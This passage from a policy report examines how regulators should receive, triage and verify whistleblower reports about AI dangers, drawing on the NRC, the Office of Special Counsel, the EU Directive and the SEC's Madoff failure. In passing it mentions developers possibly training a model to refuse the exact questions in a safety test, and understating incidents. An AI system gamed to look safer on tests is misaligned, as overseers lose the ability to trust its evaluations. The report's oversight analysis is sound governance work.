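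| Tell the reporter | Feedback within 3 months, or 6 if justified; the final outcome of any investigation | Reasons, if the office takes the matter no further | Update about every 180 days; a letter with conclusions at the end |
| Publish statistics | Member states send the European Commission yearly counts, if they have central figures | Yearly report to Congress | Monthly counts and a yearly report |

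Article 11 of the European Union's Directive sets a three-month deadline for feedback, which means information about what the authority has done or plans to do, and why. An authority can probably comply by writing on the last day to say it is still examining the memo. The Directive binds the authorities that member states designate, so the EU AI Office's similar deadlines are probably promises rather than legal duties. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page gives no deadlines.

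The Office of Special Counsel has the strongest duty to start an investigation. It has 45 days to decide whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that a disclosure shows wrongdoing or a substantial and specific danger to the public. If so, it must send the matter to the head of the agency concerned, who must investigate and report back within 60 days, unless the office allows more time. The whistleblower can usually comment on the report, and the office then tells the president and Congress whether the findings seem reasonable.

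This gives federal employees, unlike AI company employees, an official who must investigate and a second official who reads the result. But the office refers only a small minority of the disclosures it receives, and the accused agency investigates itself.

### How the NRC would handle the memo

The NRC's procedure is the most useful of the three for AI, because it deals with technical dangers inside private companies. An AI regulator that copied it could use it to handle the tester's memo.

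Any employee of the regulator could take the report and should pass it to a coordinator within five days. There is "no threshold" for accepting a concern, so nobody could turn the tester away for lack of proof. Within about 30 days, a review board of at least three people, chaired by a senior manager, would judge how serious the danger was, assign the work with estimated completion dates and record its reasons. At about the same time, the tester would receive a letter restating the concern. The letter takes little effort and is valuable because the tester could see at once if the office had misunderstood the transcripts.

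If the case stayed open, the board would meet again after six months and roughly every four months after that. The tester would eventually get a letter describing what the staff had done and concluded. If the tester objected, the board would have to meet once more, and the regulator would normally reply within 30 days.

Thirty days would be far too long to wait if an AI model were due for release in a week. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a faster process for what it calls an "overriding safety issue". Staff brief senior NRC managers, who can contact the nuclear company involved before the NRC's allegation review board meets.

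A fast response can leave the worker less protected, however. The NRC normally avoids asking a company about an allegation if this would expose the worker, or if the accused managers would be the ones to answer. In an emergency it normally asks anyway, and may reveal the worker's name if it has to. The tester's memo is urgent and accuses the managers who approved the release, so the tester might lose the usual safeguards just when they were needed. The NRC at least tells people about these limits at the start, and a recipient of reports about AI should do the same.

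Critics also dislike how often the NRC asks companies to examine complaints about themselves. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) told the agency in a letter that this is an "inherent conflict of interest" and that companies lack the NRC's power to compel testimony. It also claimed to know of companies that had investigated complaints and suppressed the results. The current procedure addresses some of these objections by requiring NRC staff to check part of the company's reply independently and allowing them to demand a second review or investigate the complaint themselves.

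An AI regulator would face the same temptation, since only the company can easily rerun the biology tests. Asking the company is a reasonable first step if the regulator already knows from the tester what an honest answer would contain.

If a caller won't leave contact details, NRC staff are supposed to note the number on the caller ID and then tell the caller that they have it. This lets them ask follow-up questions, but it is a poor fit for AI because a researcher who expected anonymity might never call again. With an anonymous inbox, staff could ask the same questions without having the number.

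### Do they meet their deadlines?

It is hard to find out how many people get an answer within three months, because EU member states don't have to report that figure. The published statistics mostly cover how many reports authorities received, how many investigations followed and how much money was involved.

In 2017, Congress extended the Office of Special Counsel's deadline for its first assessment of a report from 15 days to 45. This change is the best clue to how well the office was meeting the original deadline, and it suggests that the office had difficulty doing so.

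The NRC publishes more, updating six sets of allegation counts each month. These include allegations received, still open and substantiated, but not the share resolved within 180 days, the goal described in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*. The NRC's *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received* lists about 80 open allegations at operating reactors in June 2026. It groups them by the year they arrived, so a reader can spot a very old case but can't count all those open for more than 180 days.

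Retaliation cases seem to move slowly. According to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024, investigations can take up to a year. By the end of April 2025, the agency had not substantiated any of the retaliation concerns about reactors that it received in 2024, and most of those that warranted investigation were still open. More of them had arrived early in the year than late, so many had probably passed the 180-day mark. Engineering concerns may move faster, since an inspector can often check a valve without interviewing witnesses about a manager's motives.

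Deadlines are still useful when an office misses them, because the reporter knows when to complain. But a lawmaker who copies these procedures should also require the office to state what percentage of reports it handled on time, a figure the procedures mostly lack.

### Why agencies resist a duty to investigate everything

Agencies have limited staff, and many reports turn out to be wrong, trivial or impossible to check. Over the five years to 2024, the NRC substantiated about 22% of the concerns it received about reactors and 47% of those about other users of nuclear material. If the agency had fully investigated every reactor concern, it would have spent most of that effort on claims it could not confirm.

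The NRC can close a concern because it has too little information, or because the worker's facts are right but don't amount to a safety problem, so the low figure doesn't mean that four-fifths of the workers were mistaken. Still, an agency that has to investigate everything equally will be slower to reach the cases that matter.

American courts usually let an agency decide whether to act. In the leading case, *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, arguing that the agency had never approved them for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in its favor, holding that courts should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce the law. The justices reasoned that an agency has to weigh whether it has the staff, whether it would win and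 whether the case fits its priorities, and that judges are badly placed to second-guess those judgments.

If the FTC received the researcher's evidence about the missing pathogen test and did nothing, a lawsuit to make it act would therefore almost certainly fail. *Chaney* concerns federal agencies, but California's courts also generally let the attorney general decide whom to sue.

The ruling has an important exception when Congress has limited an agency's discretion by telling it what to do. Ten years earlier, in *Dunlop v. Bachowski*, a losing candidate in a union election had complained to the Labor Department, which declined to sue. The statute said the department "shall" investigate such complaints and "shall" sue if it found probable cause. The Supreme Court held that the department had to explain its refusal in writing, and that a judge could check whether the explanation was rational.

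Whether a court can enforce a duty therefore depends heavily on its wording. A court can enforce "shall assess each report within 30 days and give written reasons", because a judge can easily see whether the office did it, but it could hardly enforce a duty to "take AI dangers seriously".

The volume of reports is also a weaker objection for AI than for most industries. The NRC handled 261 allegations in 2024, many with several separate concerns. SB 53's channel for catastrophic risk is open only to covered employees at a small number of companies. Even 50 reports to the attorney general in a year, which would be surprisingly many, would give the office only about a fifth of the NRC's caseload. The office could assess every report, even if it couldn't investigate them all. A recipient that took tips from the general public would need a stricter filter.

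### Written reasons, faster clocks and outside review

An obvious compromise is to require the office to assess every report and, if it won't investigate, explain why in writing. The European Union lets member states allow authorities to close a case that is clearly minor, or that repeats an earlier report without new information, but the authority must tell the whistleblower why.

Reasons are useful because the reporter can correct mistakes in them. If the attorney general's office replied that the tester had switched off the model's safeguards, the tester could point to the page of the transcript that shows they were on. A form letter citing "insufficient evidence" would give the tester nothing to answer, so the law should require the office to say what it doubts.

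Sometimes the office can't safely explain its findings to the reporter. When a security weakness might affect many nuclear sites, the NRC repeats the worker's concern in its final letter but leaves out its evaluation and conclusion. An office that had confirmed a recipe for a pathogen might have to do the same. In those cases, somebody else should check the office's reasoning on the reporter's behalf.

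An inspector general, the internal watchdog of a federal agency, could review a sample of the agency's closed cases to see whether anyone competent had read the reports. In California, the State Auditor might do the same for the attorney general's office. Neither could order an investigation of an AI company. Their reviews could identify an office that habitually ignores reports, but would normally come too late to stop an imminent release. Inspectors general also have less job security since President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

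The law needs to set a shorter deadline for urgent reports. The EU Whistleblower Directive lets authorities deal with serious breaches first when they have too many reports, but it doesn't shorten the deadline for them. Before the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues a license, its staff must assess any allegation they don't expect to resolve in time and recommend whether to delay the decision. They try to finish this assessment at least 30 working days before the company is ready.

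Nobody licenses AI models in California, so there is no official decision to delay. But lawmakers could apply the same principle by making the first assessment due before the model's release. If the tester gave good reason to think the model would come out on Friday, the office would have to decide before Friday whether to call the company. Some employees would exaggerate the urgency, and officials in a hurry would make more mistakes. Those mistakes would do fairly little harm, however, because the first assessment only determines whether the office makes a phone call.

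The NRC also lets anyone petition it to take enforcement action. NRC guidance sets a goal of 90 days to acknowledge or close a petition and another 120 days to propose a decision on one it accepts, or about seven months in total. The agency announces the petitions it accepts in the government's public register. This route would be too slow and too public for the tester, but it might suit an outside group that wants a regulator to deal with a practice common to several AI companies.

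### What should happen when the deadline passes?

A deadline binds an office only if missing it has consequences. In the EU, a whistleblower whose report gets no appropriate action in time may go public and keep legal protection. An American employee who hears nothing can't tell whether the office is working on the report or has lost it, and no law sets a time after which silence counts as a refusal.

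The Office of Special Counsel instead relies on embarrassing agencies that don't respond. If the head of an agency fails to report back on time, the office must send the employee's information to the president and the congressional committees responsible for that agency, with a note of the failure. This spares the employee from having to do anything or take any further risk.

An AI law could combine the two. If the attorney general's office missed its deadline, it would have to tell a designated legislative committee the report's date and general subject, but not the dangerous details. The tester could then ask the committee to find out what had happened, with the same protection as for the original report. Sending the committee the whole memo automatically would be a mistake, because a missed deadline would then spread instructions for a weapon.

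Only a decision with reasons should meet the deadline. Otherwise, an office could meet it by sending a letter that has no substance, as it probably can under the EU's rule on feedback. A rule about an authority's silence should also not accidentally turn the deadline into a waiting period, which SB 53 does not have.

### A minimum set of duties

The table drafts the least that a law should demand of an office that receives reports about AI dangers.

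| Duty | Minimum rule | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | Reply within 7 days and restate the concern | The EU Directive's deadline; the NRC's letter |
| Assess | Assess every report within 30 days, or within 2 working days if serious harm or a release is close | The NRC's review board and emergency route |
| Investigate or explain | Open an investigation, or say in writing what the office doubts | The Office of Special Counsel; the EU Directive, for minor and repeated reports |
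| Forward | Pass on a misdirected report within a few working days and tell the reporter | The EU Directive, which says "a reasonable time" |
| Protect identity | Ask the reporter before contacting the company in a way that could expose them, unless lives are at immediate risk | The NRC's procedure |
| Report back | Send an update every month and a final result, and answer one objection | SB 53's monthly updates, which now bind only companies; the NRC's reply to objections |
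| Escalate | Notify a named oversight body of each missed deadline | The Office of Special Counsel |
| Publish | Give yearly numbers for reports received, investigated and handled on time | SB 53's yearly report; the NRC's monthly counts |

Most of these rules already bind at least one authority. The two-day limit is new, and a small office would struggle to meet it at first. But the limit covers only an initial judgment about whether to act immediately. The NRC's managers already make that judgment in emergencies, though not within a fixed number of days.

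If lawmakers adopt only part of the list, they should keep the assessment with written reasons and the notice of missed deadlines. Together these make it hard for an office to ignore a report without anyone finding out. Acknowledgments and monthly updates reassure the reporter, but an office can send them without reading the evidence.

California could add these duties to SB 53 fairly easily, because the law already names one office that must account for employees' reports. The federal bill is harder to amend because it protects reports to too many officials to sensibly hold them all to a 30-day deadline. Congress would have to assign the duties to one office. Reports to the other officials would still be protected, and those officials could choose whether to act.

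## What skills and powers does an authority need to check a technical claim?

An authority that answers every report on time can still reach the wrong conclusion if its staff don't understand the evidence. In the best-documented case, the financial analyst Harry Markopolos warned the SEC in 2000, 2001 and 2005 about Bernard Madoff, a prominent New York money manager. The SEC eventually investigated and found no fraud. In December 2008, Madoff confessed to a fraud that International Business Times' *Madoff scandal prompts dozens of SEC reforms* puts at $65 billion.

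### Thirty warning signs

Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. Markopolos had never worked for him and had no inside documents. He argued that Madoff's strategy could not produce such steady returns, and that nobody could trade as many options (contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price) as Madoff claimed to. In the 2005 version of his complaint, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", he listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

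The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, later traced each complaint about Madoff through the agency. He reported his findings in the 477-page *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) and summarized them in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009).

The 2005 complaint about Madoff went to relatively inexperienced enforcement staff, who doubted it almost immediately and turned down the complainant's offers of more evidence. They spent most of the investigation on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether his investors had received adequate disclosures, presumably because they knew how to answer those questions.

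Madoff's claim to trade options was simple to check, because outside organizations would have had records of real trades. The staff asked one of them, the NASD, whether he held any options on a certain date. It said he held none, but the staff did not follow up. They also drafted a letter to the European firms that had supposedly traded with him, then decided not to send it. Kotz concluded that following through on either inquiry would have uncovered the scheme.

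Earlier checks had also failed. In 2004 and 2005, two SEC offices examined Madoff at the same time without knowing about each other, until Madoff told one of the teams. Examiners caught him in contradictions but accepted his explanations. One team never sent a request for independent trading data because, they said, the data would take too long to review.

Kotz found no evidence that money or personal ties to Madoff's family had influenced the staff, so independence from the accused was not enough. Private investors with no legal powers saw the same warning signs and chose not to invest. The failed checks helped Madoff, who told hesitant clients that the SEC had already examined his firm. An AI company could likewise cite a case that an attorney general closed after misreading the bioweapon memo.

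### What the SEC changed

The SEC began its reforms before Kotz had finished his investigation. According to its *Post-Madoff Reforms* (2009), the SEC planned specialist units and a central system for tips, hired people with experience in trading and forensic accounting, and started training hundreds of staff as fraud examiners. It also asked Congress for the power to reward whistleblowers, which Congress granted in 2010 by creating the award program.

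Tips used to reach the SEC by many routes, including phone calls to any of its thousands of employees, according to Compliance Week. In January 2010 the SEC named the heads of five specialist units and announced an Office of Market Intelligence to collect and analyze tips, Hedgeweek reports. Ponzitracker's *SEC Unveils System Designed to Catch the Next Madoff* reports that a team of 41 people analyzed them. About 2,300 other employees could look tips up, and the FBI could see those about securities fraud.

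Two of the recommendations Kotz was drafting would suit an AI authority. Someone experienced in the subject should review a tip before the agency decides to drop it. When a tip alleges fraud, examiners should check a sample of the data with an outside organization, not just with the accused.

It is hard to tell whether the reforms would catch another Madoff, partly because there are so many tips. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, report about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and cite criticism that only 30 to 50 people sift them. That is roughly 500 to 830 tips per person a year. An AI office would receive far fewer, but a single test transcript might take days to assess.

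A recipient's competence also affects whether people report. In at least 12 of the 30 cases that Beri and Baker studied, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act. All 30 cases were famous ones in which the person did report, so this doubt may be more common among people who stayed silent.

### Reading a test result

Suppose the bioweapon memo says the model gave useful instructions in 12 of 20 attempts. Any lawyer can see that this is worrying. A specialist would ask further questions:

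- Which version of the model did the tester use, and were its final safeguards on?
- Did the tester leave out earlier attempts that failed?
- Who judged the answers useful, and did they know what result the team expected?
- Could someone with a textbook and a search engine have done as well?

The last question matters legally as well as scientifically, because SB 53 excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form. A biologist would have to answer it, while someone who knows how companies build and test models would have to answer the first question.

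Training logs, the records of how a company built a model, can show whether the version on sale is the one the tester examined. They can also show whether the company trained the model to refuse the exact questions in a safety test, which would make it look safer than it is. Few people outside the companies have worked with logs from the largest models.

State governments are especially short of people who can check technical claims. The Federation of American Scientists points out that states must carry out new AI laws without the expertise usually found in federal agencies or large private employers. The California attorney general's office planned to hire an AI expert but does not appear to have announced one.

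Under California's SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and publish evidence about them, and the government checks what they say. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on carrying out the law, Scott Singer and colleagues advise the state to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also list how the state triages incident reports among the early choices that will shape how it manages AI risks for years.

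The contributors' careers illustrate the hiring problem. One of the writers, Michael Chen, has since joined Cal OES, but another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, has gone to OpenAI. California has to compete with those companies for a small number of people, and it can't offer equity.

### Records and access to the model

The SEC could have checked Madoff's trades with outside organizations, but almost all the evidence about an AI model belongs to the company that built it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that users, researchers and competitors may notice problems with a public model, but regulators can't independently find out that a model used only internally exists, what it can do or how the company uses it.

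Companies' own reports only partly fill this gap. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) accepts that a developer could understate the risks if no outsider can check, but suggests that developers have weak incentives to mislead. That looks optimistic given California's allegation that OpenAI publicly disclosed only a fraction of its incidents.

An authority therefore needs the power to demand records, and to stop the company from deleting them first. Kotz's own investigation is a good model. The SEC's chairman asked for it late on December 16, 2008. Kotz requested the first emails the next day, and the day after that he ordered the whole agency to preserve its records on Madoff. Failed backups and lost or corrupted tapes still left large gaps, and he had to hire a company to restore what it could.

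In an AI case, the preservation order should cover the model as well as messages and test results. Companies often replace model versions, and nobody can repeat a test without the version the tester used. The order could cover every version from the past six months, so that it doesn't point to one test and the few people who ran it.

Repeating the test is the closest AI equivalent of asking the NASD about Madoff's options, because the answer doesn't depend on what the company says. The authority needs access to the model with the same safeguards the public would get, and enough computing time to try many prompts. A demonstration by the company's engineers would be a poor substitute, since they would choose the prompts.

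The table shows what the main authorities have.

| Authority | Published staff or budget for AI | Can it demand records? | Can it require access to a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Estimated that an AI program would need 28 staff and $7 million a year; actual number not published | Yes, by subpoena | Unclear without a court order |
| Cal OES | Not published | Only the reports that SB 53 makes companies send | No clear power |
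| New York's attorney general | A new AI unit, still hiring | Yes, by subpoena | Unclear without a court order |
| CAISI (US) | $10 million a year | No | No; companies agree to tests |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year | No | No; companies agree to tests |
| EU AI Office | About 36 people in the enforcement unit | Yes | Yes |

*The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that even in Europe, compulsory access depends on the Commission, and that the outside scientists who advise it can carry out an evaluation only when the Commission appoints them.

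Some lawmakers hope that private organizations can supply the missing skills. Connecticut plans a pilot from 2027 to 2030 in which a state department may approve up to five independent groups to check AI models. Developers don't have to take part, and the groups can't compel access from those that refuse. The state also can't use the groups' findings in its own civil or administrative enforcement. If a group confirmed that a model helped people make biological weapons, the state would need other evidence to prove it in such a case.

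California has gone further. Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. A week after the Carnegie report, his administration recommended requiring independent testing during training, development and deployment, and letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). These are recommendations, so they don't help the tester now. If lawmakers adopted them, California could test the memo's main claim itself and perhaps act on it even if the release broke no other law.

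Auditors may bring problems of their own. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were still learning about the evaluator's job and its pitfalls. One obvious pitfall is that an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. The state should therefore pick the auditor for any test that follows a whistleblower's report, even if the company pays.

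### Secure computers and clearances

It is safest to open the tester's transcripts on a computer with no internet connection, in a locked room, with a record of everyone who uses the computer, rather than on an ordinary office machine. To repeat the tests, the authority would also need a protected connection to the company's servers or, if it ran the model itself, machines secure enough to hold the weights. CAISI and the British institute already test unreleased models, so they must have some arrangements of this kind. California's attorney general does not appear to have announced any.

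Security clearances create another obstacle. The tester's results are probably not classified, but a federal laboratory's assessment of them might be, and a state lawyer who requested that assessment couldn't read it without a clearance. Claims about nuclear weapons are even harder to handle because US law treats information about their design as restricted even if the government did not create it. An employee whose model produced such a design should therefore talk to a lawyer with a clearance before sending it anywhere. An AI intake office needs at least one biologist and one nuclear specialist with clearances, or a standing agreement to borrow them.

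CAISI would be the natural agency to lend technical expertise. The think tank CNAS (2025) urged the federal government to fund CAISI properly and make it the government's main source of AI expertise. That would help California only if CAISI were allowed to work for states.

### How to receive evidence safely

If the attorney general's office builds a proper intake system, the tester's browser encrypts the memo before sending it, so nobody who intercepts it can read it. Encryption doesn't hide the tester's visit to the website, so the tester should use a personal device and a network such as Tor.

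The file may also identify its author, because documents often store the writer's name, the time of each edit and the folder they came from. Staff should seal the original, which a court may later need, and give investigators a copy without this information. A plain text copy omits most of it, but may still identify the author through a phrase that only one person on the biology team uses.

One or two people should hold the tester's name, in a separate system from the evidence. The investigators would know the tester only by a case number and send their questions through someone who holds the name. That way, a careless investigator or a hacked investigator's account couldn't reveal the name.

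Checking a claim can expose its source if someone shows the evidence to the wrong people. Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency, anonymously sent a secret report to a news site in 2017. Reporters gave the government a copy to check that it was real. Investigators found that only six people had printed the report, and that one of them, Winner, had emailed the news site from a work computer. An attorney general who sent the tester's transcripts to the company for comment could also expose the tester.

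Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page offers a "secure" portal for SB 53 incident reports and promises confidentiality, but doesn't explain who can open a report or how staff protect the sender. Cal OES could publish those details with little effort. The tester should ask the attorney general's office the same questions.

A successful intake office would also become a dangerous place to keep evidence. After a few years it might hold methods for defeating several companies' safeguards, descriptions of their security holes and instructions for growing pathogens. Foreign spies might target the office instead of the companies, because one break-in could expose material from several of them.

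The best protection is to collect less. The tester can tell the office where the transcripts are stored and send only a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. If the company later hands over a transcript with a different fingerprint, somebody has altered the file, though perhaps only its formatting. The office could then detect tampering without storing the recipe.

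The SEC responded to its own problem by letting thousands of employees look up a tip, which would be reckless with this material. The two teams that examined Madoff needed to know only that the other case existed, so an AI office could let many officials search a brief index of companies, models and subjects, and restrict the evidence to the people working on each case.

### A triage example

Suppose an intake office receives 200 reports a year, 5% of them serious, and a first screener catches 80% of the serious reports and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. All of these numbers are assumptions, and 200 is far more than SB 53's narrow channel is likely to receive.

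Of 200 reports, 10 are serious. The screener sends 8 of those 10 to a full check, along with 19 of the other 190. Only 8 of the 27 flagged cases, or about 30%, are therefore serious. Most flagged cases are false alarms even though the screener is usually right, because there are 19 times as many reports that aren't serious.

The office could try to miss fewer serious reports by telling the same staff to forward anything doubtful. Suppose they then catch 95% of serious reports but wrongly flag 30% of the others. A specialist might also catch 95% but wrongly flag only 5%. The last column assumes that a full check takes one person four weeks.

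| First screen | Cases going forward | Serious cases among them | Serious reports missed | Weeks of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screener | 27 | 8 | 2 | 108 |
| Same staff, forwarding anything doubtful | 66.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 266 |
| Specialist | 19 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 76 |

(Half a report a year means one every two years.)

The cautious staff and the specialist miss equally few serious reports, but the cautious staff create more than three times as much work. At 45 working weeks a year, the office would need about six people to check the cautious staff's cases and fewer than two to check the specialist's. Even though reading all 200 reports at one a day would take the specialist most of a year, hiring one would still save money. Fewer companies would also have to answer questions about false alarms, and fewer employees would risk exposure needlessly.

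The share of serious reports matters too. If only safety staff could use the channel, perhaps 20% of reports would be serious. The original screener would then forward 48 cases a year, two-thirds of them serious, but the screener would miss 8 serious reports instead of 2. A channel with a higher share of serious reports therefore needs a better screener.

Missed reports are hard to find afterward. In the first example, the screener sets aside 173 reports, 2 of them serious. An auditor who reread 40 of these at random would have only about a 41% chance of finding at least one of the serious reports. Having a second person reread all 173 would be more reliable, as long as that person had different training. Several SEC teams looked at Madoff and made much the same mistakes.

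Some reports are too dangerous to leave to a screener's judgment. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tested them on ten cases. Three kinds of incident go straight to the highest level even if nobody has been harmed yet: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, stolen model weights, and loss of control by the developer. They took the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

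By comparison, SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident would be a poor filter for employees' warnings. Gomez and colleagues point out that the theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or loss of property. The developer may see the theft but never the harm, which happens elsewhere. An office that applied this definition would set aside the bioweapon memo, because nobody has used the model to hurt anyone.

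Their own criteria aren't foolproof. They led to escalation in five of the ten cases and a lower-level alert in two, and discarded the other three. One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, and another was about a credible warning that nobody had passed on. A discarded case needs no international response, but national authorities shouldn't necessarily ignore it. An office that adopts a checklist should still have a specialist read the cases it discards.
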